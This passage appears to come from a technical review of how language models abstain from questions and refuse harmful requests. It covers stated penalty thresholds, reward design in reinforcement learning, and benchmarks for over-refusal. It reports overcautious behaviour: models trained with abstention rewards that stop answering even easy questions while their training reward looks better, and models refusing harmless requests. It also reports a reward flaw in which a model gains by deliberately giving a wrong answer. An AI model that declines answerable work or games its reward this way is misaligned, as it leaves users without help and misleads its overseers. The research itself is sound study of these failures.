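Models can also adjust to a stated penalty without the check, which asks them each question twice. Stating a penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's score from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. With the check and an unstated penalty, GPT-5 scored 28 and Grok 4 scored 21, so the check helped GPT-5 more than stating the penalty did.

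The models abstained more at higher penalties in all cases except one, but still not enough. The table compares their scores per 100 questions, without the check, when the prompt stated the penalty and when it did not. The scores for stated penalties come from the study, as quoted by Moon (2026) in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. The others are estimates from each model's right and wrong answers when the prompt gave no rule.

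| Model | Penalty of 3, unstated | Penalty of 3, stated | Penalty of 9, unstated | Penalty of 9, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | about −13 | −5 | about −180 | −150 |
| GPT-5 | about −83 | −31 | about −350 | −134 |
| Grok 4 | about −92 | −17 | about −370 | −119 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about −53 | −20 | about −230 | −101 |

Stating the penalty cut each model's loss by more than half, except for Gemini 3 Pro at a penalty of 9. But all four models still scored below 0, the score for never answering, at both penalties. This means that less than 75% of their answers were right under a penalty of 3, and less than 90% under a penalty of 9.

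### What following a threshold requires

A model may score badly under a stated rule because it misjudges its own answers or because it doesn't apply the rule. Moon breaks the task into three requirements. The model must treat abstaining as an available reply, compare the threshold with a probability of being right, and base its decision on a usable estimate of that probability.

Moon's November 2026 experiment covers 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The questions were short and factual, taken from TriviaQA, a trivia collection, and PopQA, which includes many obscure facts. Moon used Kalai and colleagues' wording of the rule, with and without an extra line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain".

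At a threshold of 0.75, that line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered the rate by 5.5 points, although the rule requires abstention to rise. The line also raised abstention from 4% to 54% when there was no scoring rule.

Abstention was already at 93% at the lowest threshold, so it had little room to rise. But Moon also tested eight other open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In four of them, the abstention rate under the "I abstain" line was only 38% to 66%, and raising the threshold still added at most 3.4 percentage points.

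Other changes of wording had large effects too:

| Instruction, at a threshold of 0.75 where it states one | Average abstention |
|---|---|
| The rule, after a request to keep the reply to a few words | 9% |
| "Only answer" if more than 75% sure, otherwise abstain | 10% |
| The original rule | 20% |
| The rule as points, with 0 for "I don't know" | 24% |
| The rule as points, with 0.75 for "I don't know" | 35% |
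| Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold | 55% |
| The original rule plus the "I abstain" line | 91% |

The four instructions that gave the model exact words for abstaining produced the four highest abstention rates. Moon can't fully separate the effect of supplying the words from the effect of restricting the reply's format, because the "I abstain" line does both. But a request for brevity also restricts the format, and it lowered abstention.

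### Inconsistent decisions

A model that declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 should also decline it at 0.9, provided its confidence in the answer stays the same. Moon checked this on 1,000 questions at five thresholds. Under the original rule, the checkpoints broke this pattern on 13.5% of questions on average, and the final version of OLMo 3 7B did so on 40.1%. Some of these cases may not be failures to follow the rule, because stating a different threshold might change a model's confidence.

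With the "I abstain" line, decisions were much more consistent, mostly because the models declined nearly everything. The checkpoints got 47% of the questions right on average when they had to answer, and using their own confidence signals better would have let them answer many more. Declining nearly everything would follow the rule only if the models believed that almost every answer was more likely wrong than right.

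Moon tested whether the models could apply a threshold at all when they were given the probability that their answer was correct. Moon showed each model its own answer, stated that probability and the rule, and asked whether to answer or abstain. For example, at a stated probability of 80%, the model should answer under a threshold of 0.5 and abstain under 0.9. Moon measured how far the model's probability of answering fell from the lower threshold to the higher one, then subtracted the fall in cases where both thresholds require the same decision. The resulting score is 1 for a model that follows the rule exactly and 0 for one that ignores the threshold. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

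The average rose to 0.182 when the prompt described an unspecified quiz question instead of a real one, so some models can partly make the comparison but don't when they see their own answer. Two of the models also weighed their own view of the answer about as heavily as the stated probability, so low scores don't always mean they couldn't compare two numbers. The larger Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 with real questions, but raising the threshold barely changed how often it abstained when it had to judge its own answers.

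Moon's results are less clear on whether the models declined the right questions. Under the original rule, they withheld more correct answers on average than P(True), the self-check score, would have at the same coverage. But this difference varied between checkpoints and depended on how Moon graded the replies. With the "I abstain" line, P(True) had no clear advantage.

### Moving the threshold outside the model

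An engineer can also apply the threshold to a confidence score instead of asking the model to follow it. Moon made each model answer every question, rescaled its P(True) scores with labelled examples, and kept only the answers that scored above the threshold. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 kept 46%, 17% and 4% of the answers. With the "I abstain" line, the models answered 7% to 9% of the questions at every threshold.

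At 0.5, where an abstention counts as half a point, the external threshold scored 9.2 points per 100 questions more than never answering. The "I abstain" line scored 2.5 more, and perfect selection would have scored 23.7 more. At 0.75, the two methods' scores were too close to tell which was better, and at 0.9, both were within a point of never answering. The external threshold's advantage at 0.5 probably comes from answering more questions, since P(True) was not clearly better at choosing which ones to answer.

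This comparison also favoured the external threshold, because the labelled examples came from the same questions as the test. When Moon rescaled the scores on TriviaQA and applied them to PopQA's more obscure questions, 29% of the answers passed the external threshold at 0.75. It scored 7.1 points per 100 below the "I abstain" line, and worse than never answering. When Moon rescaled on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA, the threshold was too strict but still beat the line by 10.4 points at 0.5.

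Training the model to follow the stated threshold only partly worked. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on 2,276 TriviaQA questions to answer only when its rescaled P(True) was above the threshold in the prompt, which was either 0.5 or 0.9. The trained model answered 31% of the test questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a more lenient threshold it had not been trained on. A version trained at four thresholds did better, answering 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. It also scored higher than a model that never answers at 0.4 and 0.6, two thresholds it had not seen, but not at 0.75.

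Both versions lost nearly all their trained caution when asked for a reply of a few words, and the share of questions they answered at the 0.75 threshold rose to about 93%. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, did better in a single run, even though it hadn't seen that threshold in training. Its score there rose from −5.4 to 8.8 points per 100 questions after training, under a penalty of 3. The failure on OLMo 3 therefore doesn't show that models can't learn to follow a threshold.

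### Do larger models follow the number?

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that several larger models also ignored the stated penalty. In their test, RiskEval, they told ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, the penalty for each error, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. They asked the models either to answer and give a confidence level or to abstain. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam and two other sets, one of graduate-level science questions and one of school mathematics problems.

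The models almost never abstained, even when a penalty of 100 meant they needed 99% confidence to justify answering. Adding an instruction to abstain when not confident enough made little difference. Their stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty, as it should, because the stakes don't affect whether an answer is right.

Wang and colleagues then applied the correct threshold to the models' stated confidence. They divided each score by one plus the penalty, so that being wrong on every question scores close to −1 and never answering scores 0. For penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, applying the threshold raised GPT-5-mini's score from −0.537 to −0.087 and GPT-5-nano's from −0.688 to −0.004. All ten models improved, but none reached 0, because their stated confidence was still too high, though informative enough to avoid most of the losses.

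The prompt may have contributed to the low abstention. It asked the models for their best answer, and it gave the scoring but not the confidence threshold that follows from it. GPT-5-mini can abstain, since it declined most of SimpleQA's questions in Kalai and colleagues' experiment without being told of any penalty.

GPT-4o, by contrast, abstained too often. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave it 1,000 SimpleQA questions rewritten with four options. They told it to abstain by choosing a fifth option if its confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. As the threshold rose, GPT-4o abstained more often and was more accurate on the questions it answered. However, Moon notes that it abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of only 10%.

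Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence exceeded a stated threshold, and estimated that confidence from its answer probabilities in a separate run. When its confidence was 80%, the model should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46%. It may have abstained too often because abstaining meant asking an all-knowing AI for advice, which sounds more useful than admitting ignorance.

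Models also differed in how they weighed confidence against the threshold. An extra percentage point of confidence should offset a one-point increase in the threshold. It offset 1.80 points in GPT-4o, 1.49 in an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, 1.05 in DeepSeek and 0.66 in Gemma 3 27B. With GPT-4o's prompt, Gemma hardly abstained until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers therefore generated 20 rewordings and used the one that made it abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%, so Gemma's result depends on a favourable prompt.

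They also showed that confidence affects whether a model abstains. In a test with no stated threshold, they pushed Gemma's internal activity towards patterns typical of high or low confidence. Gemma abstained 7.0% of the time with the strongest push towards high confidence and 66.5% of the time with the strongest push towards low confidence. A model may therefore use its confidence to decide whether to answer but still give a stated threshold too much or too little weight.

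The multiple-choice tests in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) used both high and low stakes. If refusing scores 0, a model that gains 1 point for a right answer and loses 8 for a wrong one should answer only when it is at least 89% sure. If it gains 8 and loses 1, the threshold falls to 11%, so it should answer every four-option question, since even a blind guess has a 25% chance of being right. Moon reports that frontier models refused more as the penalty grew but did not maximise their scores. They chose better when the prompt split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score.

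### Rewarding abstention in the prompt

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined a request for confidence, a stated payoff for each outcome and five general principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. In the main test, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and an abstention earned 0.4, which puts the threshold for answering at 70% confidence. After each abstention, the researchers made the model guess, so they could tell whether it had withheld a right answer or a wrong one.

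They scored this by adding the share of wrong answers withheld to the share of right answers given, then subtracting 1. Random abstention scores 0 and perfect abstention scores 1. Averaged over three models on PopQA, the combined prompt scored 28.7% higher than the best alternative at matched coverage, a threshold on stated confidence. For GPT-5 mini, however, the threshold scored 0.482 and the combined prompt 0.444.

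Simply telling models to say "I don't know" when uncertain affected them very differently. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 29%, and Llama-3-8B only 0.2%. Zong and colleagues found that the payoff for abstaining affected models' choices more than any other part of the prompt. Moon suggests that whether the prompt rewards abstention at all may matter more than the size of the reward. That would fit Moon's own tests, where the threshold was also the reward for abstaining and changing it had little effect.

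Despite better selection, GPT-5 mini still answered too often for the payoffs stated in the combined prompt. It answered 56.4% of the questions and got 35.5% of those wrong, which would earn about 34 points per 100 questions under those payoffs, while never answering would earn 40. The simpler "I don't know" prompt, which didn't mention the payoffs, would have earned about 45 because GPT-5 mini answered fewer questions and made far fewer errors.

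The results do not consistently follow model size. The four frontier models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek all responded to a stated number, while the open models in Moon's study barely did. On SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, none of Moon's four final models abstained detectably more at 0.9 than at 0.75. But several large models in RiskEval also hardly reacted, and the studies used different questions and prompts. Kalai and colleagues tested their frontier models in February 2026, so newer models may follow a stated threshold better.

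### Users seldom state a threshold

People who ask a chatbot about a drug dose don't specify a 9-point penalty for errors. Kalai and colleagues accept that tests without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use, and that they could measure whether a model recognises how serious an error would be, although the harms are hard to score. They defend open rubrics by pointing out that people also behave differently in exams and in daily life. They argue that a model that knows the scoring can guess in a test and still be cautious elsewhere, whereas unstated accuracy scoring makes it always behave as if it were taking an exam.

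GPT-5-mini's results support this argument, since it abstained often by default and guessed when told to. Open rubrics can therefore stop accuracy tests from penalising cautious models, but results under them are weaker evidence of how a model will behave when nobody states the stakes. Moon's results strengthen that doubt. If one extra line can move abstention from 20% to 91%, good behaviour under one wording is weak evidence of how a model will behave across the many ways users phrase a question.

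Stated thresholds may still help a company that builds a product on a model, because it can put the same instruction in every prompt. The company would have to test that exact wording on its own kind of questions and compare the result with an external threshold.

### What to report besides the abstention rate

A model can abstain often and still choose poorly which questions to answer. At a threshold of 0.75, OLMo 3 7B declined 88% of 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified and answered the other 24 incorrectly. Moon therefore recommends also reporting whether the model's decisions on the same questions change consistently as the threshold changes, and how the questions it answers compare with those another confidence signal would select at the same coverage. Reports should also include the score for never answering, which shows whether the model's answers were worth giving at the stated penalty.

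Evaluators also need to publish the exact prompt and explain what they count as an abstention. In Moon's tests, an AI grader judged that many replies gave no answer, even though they didn't say "I don't know" in their first sentence. For one version of OLMo 3 trained by reinforcement learning, the AI grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while a rule that looked for abstention phrases in the first sentence counted 1%.

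## Can models be trained to abstain without fixing how often they do?

Training can teach a model to abstain when it would probably be wrong, but the trained model usually has a single level of coverage, which developers find hard to choose in advance or change later. A filter outside the model can withhold answers with low confidence scores. Developers can adjust the filter's threshold to trade coverage against risk, but the filter can't improve the answers themselves.

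### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

In R-Tuning, which Zhang, Diao and colleagues published in 2024, developers test a model on its training questions, then fine-tune it to express uncertainty about the ones it got wrong. Wei, Yang and colleagues used a version of this method as a baseline in *TruthRL* (2026). They sampled 256 answers to each training question, and if none was right, they made "I don't know" the correct reply.

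These labels go out of date as the model changes, and training on them can teach the model to abstain too broadly. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a model this way on factual questions and tested it on school mathematics. The model got 83.0% of the problems right before the fine-tuning, but afterwards it declined 91.3% of them and got 2.4% right.

### Rewards of +1, 0 and −1

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own current attempts instead of from fixed labels. A common method, GRPO, samples a group of replies to the same question, scores each one and subtracts the group's average from each score. Training then makes above-average replies more likely and below-average ones less likely.

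Suppose a group contains one right answer, one abstention and two wrong answers:

| Reply | Two-valued reward | Relative to average | Three-valued reward | Relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | +1.5 | 1 | +1.25 |
| Abstention | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Each wrong answer | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.75 |

With two-valued rewards, training discourages the abstention exactly as much as a wrong answer, so the model doesn't learn to prefer abstaining. Three-valued rewards encourage the abstention instead. If a group contains only abstentions and wrong answers, the model learns nothing from two-valued rewards, but three-valued rewards still favour abstaining. GRPO usually also divides each reward's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation, which changes the size of the difference but not its sign.

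With three-valued rewards, an abstention scores above average only if the group has more wrong answers than right ones. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this puts the threshold at a 50% chance of being right, which is Chow's rule with an error penalty of 1. Reinforced Hesitation, which Mohamadi, Wang and Li proposed in 2025, also rewards abstention directly.

Wei and colleagues tested both schemes on Llama-3.1-8B, which used retrieved documents to answer factual questions from the CRAG dataset. Before training, it got 48.8% right and 43.5% wrong. With two-valued rewards, it got 60.3% right and 39.5% wrong, and almost never abstained. With three-valued rewards, a method they call TruthRL, it got 56.6% right and only 19.4% wrong. TruthRL also avoided the problem on school mathematics, where the model declined just 2.7% of the problems and got 84.6% right.

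### Why abstention can take over

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *KARL* that the same three rewards can make a model abstain from everything. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, with three batch sizes. Accuracy fell early in training each time, and with the smallest batches the model soon declined every question. All replies in a group then received the same reward, so the model had nothing more to learn from.

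They traced the collapse to groups that contained only wrong answers and abstentions. Early in training, these were the most common of the groups that affect abstention. In such a group, abstaining scores above average whenever its reward is even slightly higher than a wrong answer's. The model therefore learns to abstain before it learns which questions it can answer.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why the model may not recover. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, which should pull an overcautious model back towards answering. Let *p* be the probability of answering, *v* its log-odds and *v*₀ the original log-odds. The strength of the pull is proportional to

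$$p(1-p)\,(v_0 - v)$$

If the original model answered 99% of the time, the expression is about 1.15 when *p* has fallen to 50%, but only 0.011 when it has fallen to 0.1%. The pull is about a hundred times weaker even though the model has drifted much further. The effect of the reward also contains the factor *p*(1 − *p*), so it shrinks too.

In their analysis, collapse into never answering requires three conditions: answering every question loses points on average, the model uses the same limited signal to decide whether to answer easy and hard questions, and abstaining is one of the actions that training rewards. As the model stops answering, its average reward rises towards zero, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

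Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard questions on which answering everything lost points overall. On 500 easy questions that the model could answer correctly, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. When they removed the rewards for the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000, so those rewards had caused the model to stop answering the easy ones. A 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering within ten steps, but it started again after more than 6,000.

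Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also cancel the designer's chosen penalty. Suppose seven replies in a group of eight are abstentions and the eighth is wrong. With an error penalty of 9, the wrong answer scores 7.9 below the average, and the standard deviation is about 3.0. With a penalty of 1, it scores 0.88 below the average, and the standard deviation is 0.33. Dividing gives −2.65 in both cases, and a single right answer among seven abstentions would get +2.65. Once answers are rare, training therefore behaves as if the penalty were 1, and a designer who wanted a 90% threshold gets a 50% threshold.

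TruthRL already uses a penalty of 1, so this cancellation doesn't affect it. Che and colleagues also suggest that answering everything may not have been a losing strategy on TruthRL's training questions. The test results are consistent with that. Before training, Wei and colleagues' model had more right answers than wrong ones on CRAG, whereas Gao and colleagues' model had 38.7% right and 55.3% wrong on Natural Questions.

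### Rewards that depend on the question

To fix this, Gao and colleagues penalise abstention if at least one reply in the group is right and reward it if none is. They also train in two stages. In the first, half the questions use a plain reward for right answers, so that the model learns what it can answer before it learns to abstain. When all first-stage questions used the plain reward, the model stopped abstaining completely, so the second stage had no abstentions to reward.

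On Natural Questions, their method answered 42.7% of questions correctly and 16.7% incorrectly, compared with 34.9% and 11.5% for TruthRL. They describe this as a better balance, but the model also answered more questions, and a smaller share of its answers were right (72% against 75%). If a right answer earns one point and abstaining earns none, their method scores higher than TruthRL only when the penalty for an error is below 1.5 points. The two results may just be different points on the same tradeoff between coverage and accuracy.

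*TIAR* instead makes the abstention reward 1 − 2*p*, where *p* is now the model's estimated chance of answering the question correctly. At a 20% chance, abstaining earns 0.6 and answering earns −0.6 on average. This gap is twice as large as with a fixed abstention reward of 0, which strengthens the training signal. The two rewards are still equal at *p* = 0.5, so the threshold stays the same.

### Does the abstention reward control coverage?

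Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, found that raising the reward for abstaining makes a model abstain more often, and they call the reward a direct control. But *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* retrained TruthRL with three different abstention rewards and found that coverage varied by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings. The table shows how often models abstained after training with each reward. Its first two rows come from Jha and colleagues, the third from Wei and colleagues, and the last two from the retraining experiment.

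| Model and questions | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 2B, medical multiple choice | 0% | 7% | 78% | 100% | – |
| Qwen3-4B, medical multiple choice | 0% | 6.5% | 16% | 41% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG with documents | 15% | – | 24% | – | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 48% | – | 49% | – | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PopQA | 62% | – | 57% | – | 54% |

In the last row, abstention even falls as its reward rises. The retraining experiment also tested lower abstention rewards on Qwen2.5-7B. At −1, where an abstention scores the same as a wrong answer, the model answered nearly everything. Coverage dropped abruptly at −0.9 and changed little at higher rewards.

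The type of question may explain much of the disagreement. If a group contains only abstentions and wrong answers, dividing by the standard deviation gives the same result whether abstaining earns −0.9 or 0. The size of the abstention reward matters only in groups that also contain a right answer. With four options, a model that guesses blindly eight times has a 90% chance of at least one right answer, while on an obscure open question it has almost no chance. Multiple-choice questions should therefore produce more groups where the reward's size matters, and retrieved documents could have a similar effect. None of these papers tests this explanation, and they also differ in models and training settings.

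Granite's abstention rate rose abruptly, from 7% to 78%, when the reward for abstaining increased from −0.25 to 0. The untrained model got 46.8% of the questions right, so answering everything would earn about −0.06 points per question, which falls within that range. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found a similar pattern in seven training set-ups, one of which rewarded "I don't know" on school mathematics. They compared the average reward for an attempt with the reward for a safe reply that always earned one. Models kept making attempts whenever these earned more on average, and in six of the set-ups they mostly stopped at some lower average reward. Their training did not divide by the standard deviation.

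Changing how often a model abstains also doesn't guarantee that it declines the right questions. On difficult open-ended mathematics, Granite almost never abstained at first, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reinforce. Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned it on "I don't know" labels, and varying the reward then moved abstention from 5% to 98%. But with a reward of −0.5, the model answered just over half the problems and got only 39% of those right, while the original model got 50% right when answering everything. Qwen3-4B did improve on the medical questions, where a reward of 0.3 raised the share of its answers that were right from 67.5% to about 82%, although the test had only about 100 questions.

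### Better answers or better abstention?

A trained model can have fewer errors than a filtered one at the same coverage because it gives better answers or because it chooses better which ones to withhold. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* separates the two effects with an exact equation:

$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

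Here *r*(*c*) is the selective risk at coverage *c*, and *r*₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. *Answering ability*, *G*<sub>ans</sub>, is the number of original errors that training corrected minus the number of correct answers it made wrong, all divided by the number of questions answered. *Distinguishing ability*, *G*<sub>dis</sub>, is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong.

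Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. A filter withholds 30 of its answers, 24 of them wrong, which leaves 16 errors among 70 answers, a risk of 23%. A trained model also declines 30 questions, 24 of which the original got wrong, but makes only 11 errors on the other 70, a risk of 16%. Both have the same distinguishing ability (24/30, or 0.8), so the trained model's lower risk comes entirely from better answers.

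The measured results were close to this example. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined were ones the original model would have got wrong. The figure was 84.6% for a filter applied to the original model and based on semantic entropy, the spread of meanings among repeated answers. A filter based on average token probability reached 59.5%. TruthRL still had lower risk than the semantic-entropy filter, at 26.9% against 31.3%, because it gave better answers.

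The researchers then trained the models only to answer correctly and afterwards fitted a filter that probes the model's internal activity, a method they call TAPS. At matched coverage, TAPS had an average risk 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. Unlike TruthRL, it could also serve users who want different levels of coverage. Adding a filter to TruthRL can only reduce coverage further, because the filter has no answer to release when the model has already declined.

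TAPS's average advantage over TruthRL comes entirely from Qwen3-8B, where its risk was 5.05 points lower. Its risk was 0.30 points higher on the other two models. The result suggests that a developer can keep coverage adjustable with little loss of accuracy, but it doesn't show that TAPS is generally more accurate than TruthRL. Even the semantic-entropy filter on the original model had lower average risk than R-Tuning and UCPO, another reinforcement-learning method.

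Training for accuracy can weaken a model's confidence signals, as it did for Llama-3.1-8B, though refitting the probe largely avoided the problem. All three models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the comparison may give different results for larger models.

### Training confidence instead of silence

Developers can also train a model to answer every question and state its confidence, then apply a confidence threshold for abstaining only when the model is in use. RLCR, which Damani, Puri and colleagues proposed in 2025, rewards both correct answers and accurate confidence. It measures the accuracy of the confidence with the Brier score, the squared gap between stated confidence and outcome. Because the model never abstains during training, it can't learn to abstain from everything.

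The reward for correctness is essential. Che and colleagues, who recommend a similar method, analyse a reward of the form

$$\alpha Y + 1 - (Y - c)^2$$

where *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *c* is now the reported confidence and α is the weight on correctness. Suppose α is 0 and the model has a 40% chance of being right. If it reports 40%, it earns 0.76 on average. It could earn 1 by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and reporting 0%. With α = 2, honest effort earns 1.56 and the deliberate error still earns 1. Che and colleagues show that any weight above 1 always makes a more accurate answer worth more.

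When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained with a weight of 2 on the same mixture of questions that had made it stop answering, coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. A 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy in a single run. Both experiments used a simple probe to read confidence from the model's internal state, so they did not test whether a model can learn to state its confidence in words.

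### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

Training for accuracy can also make models worse at recognising questions that have no definite answer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AbstentionBench* with more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. One example asks how much medicine to give a dog, at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. They compared two models trained for step-by-step reasoning with the ordinary models they were made from. The reasoning models did better on answerable questions but abstained 24% less often, on average, on unanswerable ones.

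The reasoning models often gave definite final answers even when their reasoning expressed doubt. Letting one of them reason for longer raised its accuracy but did not improve its abstention, and on one dataset abstention got worse. Kirichenko and colleagues also examined Tülu 3, an open model with published versions from each stage of training. Abstention declined after the stage that rewards checkable correct answers, as expected when an abstention earns no more than an error. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models.

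*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable, even when they fail to abstain. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues found the same weakness in newer open models, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. These models identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning, but often continued anyway. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four small models with a reward for correct outcomes and a penalty for reasoning past that point. Abstention performance rose by 14.7% on average, reasoning shortened by 44%, and the models could still answer ordinary questions. The weakness therefore comes from how developers train reasoning, and different rewards can reduce it.

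Commercial models from autumn 2026 differ greatly in how often they abstain. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight of them, set to high reasoning effort, 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research. Each question had an option to abstain and appeared in two versions, one that included the right answer and one that replaced it with a wrong answer. When the right answer was present, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Claude models abstained 36% to 49% of the time, and ChatGPT Astra abstained 63% of the time.

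Removing the right answer raised abstention by only five percentage points on average. ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the largest increases, about 11 points, and the only statistically significant ones. Wilcox and colleagues did not test the same models without reasoning, so the results can't show whether reasoning training caused the weak response. The difficulty of the questions may also have contributed, because a model that can't determine the right answer can't detect that it is missing.

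## How does the tradeoff work for refusals of harmful requests?

A system that refuses harmful requests also has a threshold. If it refuses more readily, it gives fewer harmful answers but also refuses more acceptable requests. The score it compares with the threshold has to estimate the chance that someone will use the answer to do harm, rather than the chance that the answer is right.

The two possible errors are *over-refusal*, declining an acceptable request, and *harmful compliance*, helping with a request that the system should have declined. They usually hurt different people. Refusing to tell a nurse which dose of a painkiller is dangerous hurts the nurse, while helping a fraudster with a scam hurts victims who take no part in the conversation. Someone who asks a factual question usually gains from a right answer and suffers from a wrong one, so they could sensibly choose the threshold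 for answering. A fraudster would choose no threshold, which is one reason developers set the rules for refusals themselves.

### Why most flagged requests are harmless

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter flags 95% of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the others. Out of a million requests:

| | Flagged | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |

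Only 95 of the roughly 5,095 flagged requests are harmful, or 1.9%. The filter does separate the two kinds, since a flagged request is nearly 190 times as likely to be harmful as an average one. But harmless requests are so common that even 0.5% of them far outnumber the harmful ones. In general,

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

where π is the share of all requests that are harmful, *d* is the share of harmful requests that the filter flags, and *f* is the share of harmless ones that it flags. If one request in 100 were harmful, 66% of the flagged requests would be harmful. On a test set made up half of harmful requests, the figure would be 99.5%. A filter that looks almost perfect in testing can therefore be wrong about nearly everyone it blocks in use.

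The threshold may still be right. Suppose helping with a harmful request is *H* times as bad as refusing a harmless one. By Chow's rule, with harm in place of error, the system should refuse when the chance of harm is above 1/(1 + *H*). If *H* is 1,000, the threshold is about 0.1%, so the system should refuse a request with a 0.2% chance of harm, even though 499 in 500 such requests are harmless. The filter in the example blocks about 53 harmless requests for each harmful one, so it is better than no filter if *H* is above 53.

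Whether to make the filter stricter depends only on the additional requests it would block. Suppose a stricter threshold catches 97% of harmful requests but flags 1.5% of harmless ones. Per million requests, it stops two more harmful ones and blocks about 10,000 more harmless ones, or 5,000 harmless requests for each harmful one. That may be worthwhile if the harmful requests are for help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people, but not if they are for help with a petty scam. A single threshold for all kinds of harm will therefore be too strict for some or too lenient for others.

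Checking requests in two stages can reduce false alarms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes such a filter for cybersecurity. A probe of the model's internal activations screens all traffic, and a separate language model examines only what the probe flags. Suppose the probe flags 99% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones, and the second stage flags 96% of the harmful requests it receives and 5% of the harmless ones. Together, the two stages still catch 95% of harmful requests, but false alarms fall from about 5,000 per million to 1,000. The slower second model also processes only 2% of the traffic.

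Coverage and selective risk are not very informative here. The single-stage filter has 99.5% coverage and cuts selective risk from 0.01% to 0.0005%, but a system with no filter would already be harmless 99.99% of the time. Developers therefore usually report separate error rates for harmful and harmless requests.

### Measuring over-refusal

Two public benchmarks established how to measure over-refusal. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, has 250 safe prompts that look unsafe, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). OR-Bench, which Cui and colleagues released in 2024, used language models to produce 80,000 harmless prompts that look harmful. Both also include prompts that a model should refuse, because a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

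Anthropic's own tests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. The table shows how often five of its models helped with harmful requests and how often they refused harmless ones on sensitive subjects. It gives results for each model on its own and on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which adds a *system prompt* of standing instructions. Harmful compliance is 100% minus Anthropic's reported rate of harmless responses.

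| Model | Harmful compliance, alone | Over-refusal, alone | Harmful compliance, claude.ai | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0% | 0.47% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 0.09% | 1.46% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.59% | 0.80% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.01% | 0.46% | 0.59% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.91% | 0.03% | – | – |

The system prompt makes every model more cautious. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on what share of sensitive requests is harmful. For each harmful response it prevents, the prompt makes Fable 5.1 refuse about seven more harmless requests if one in 100 sensitive requests is harmful, and about 700 more if one in 10,000 is.

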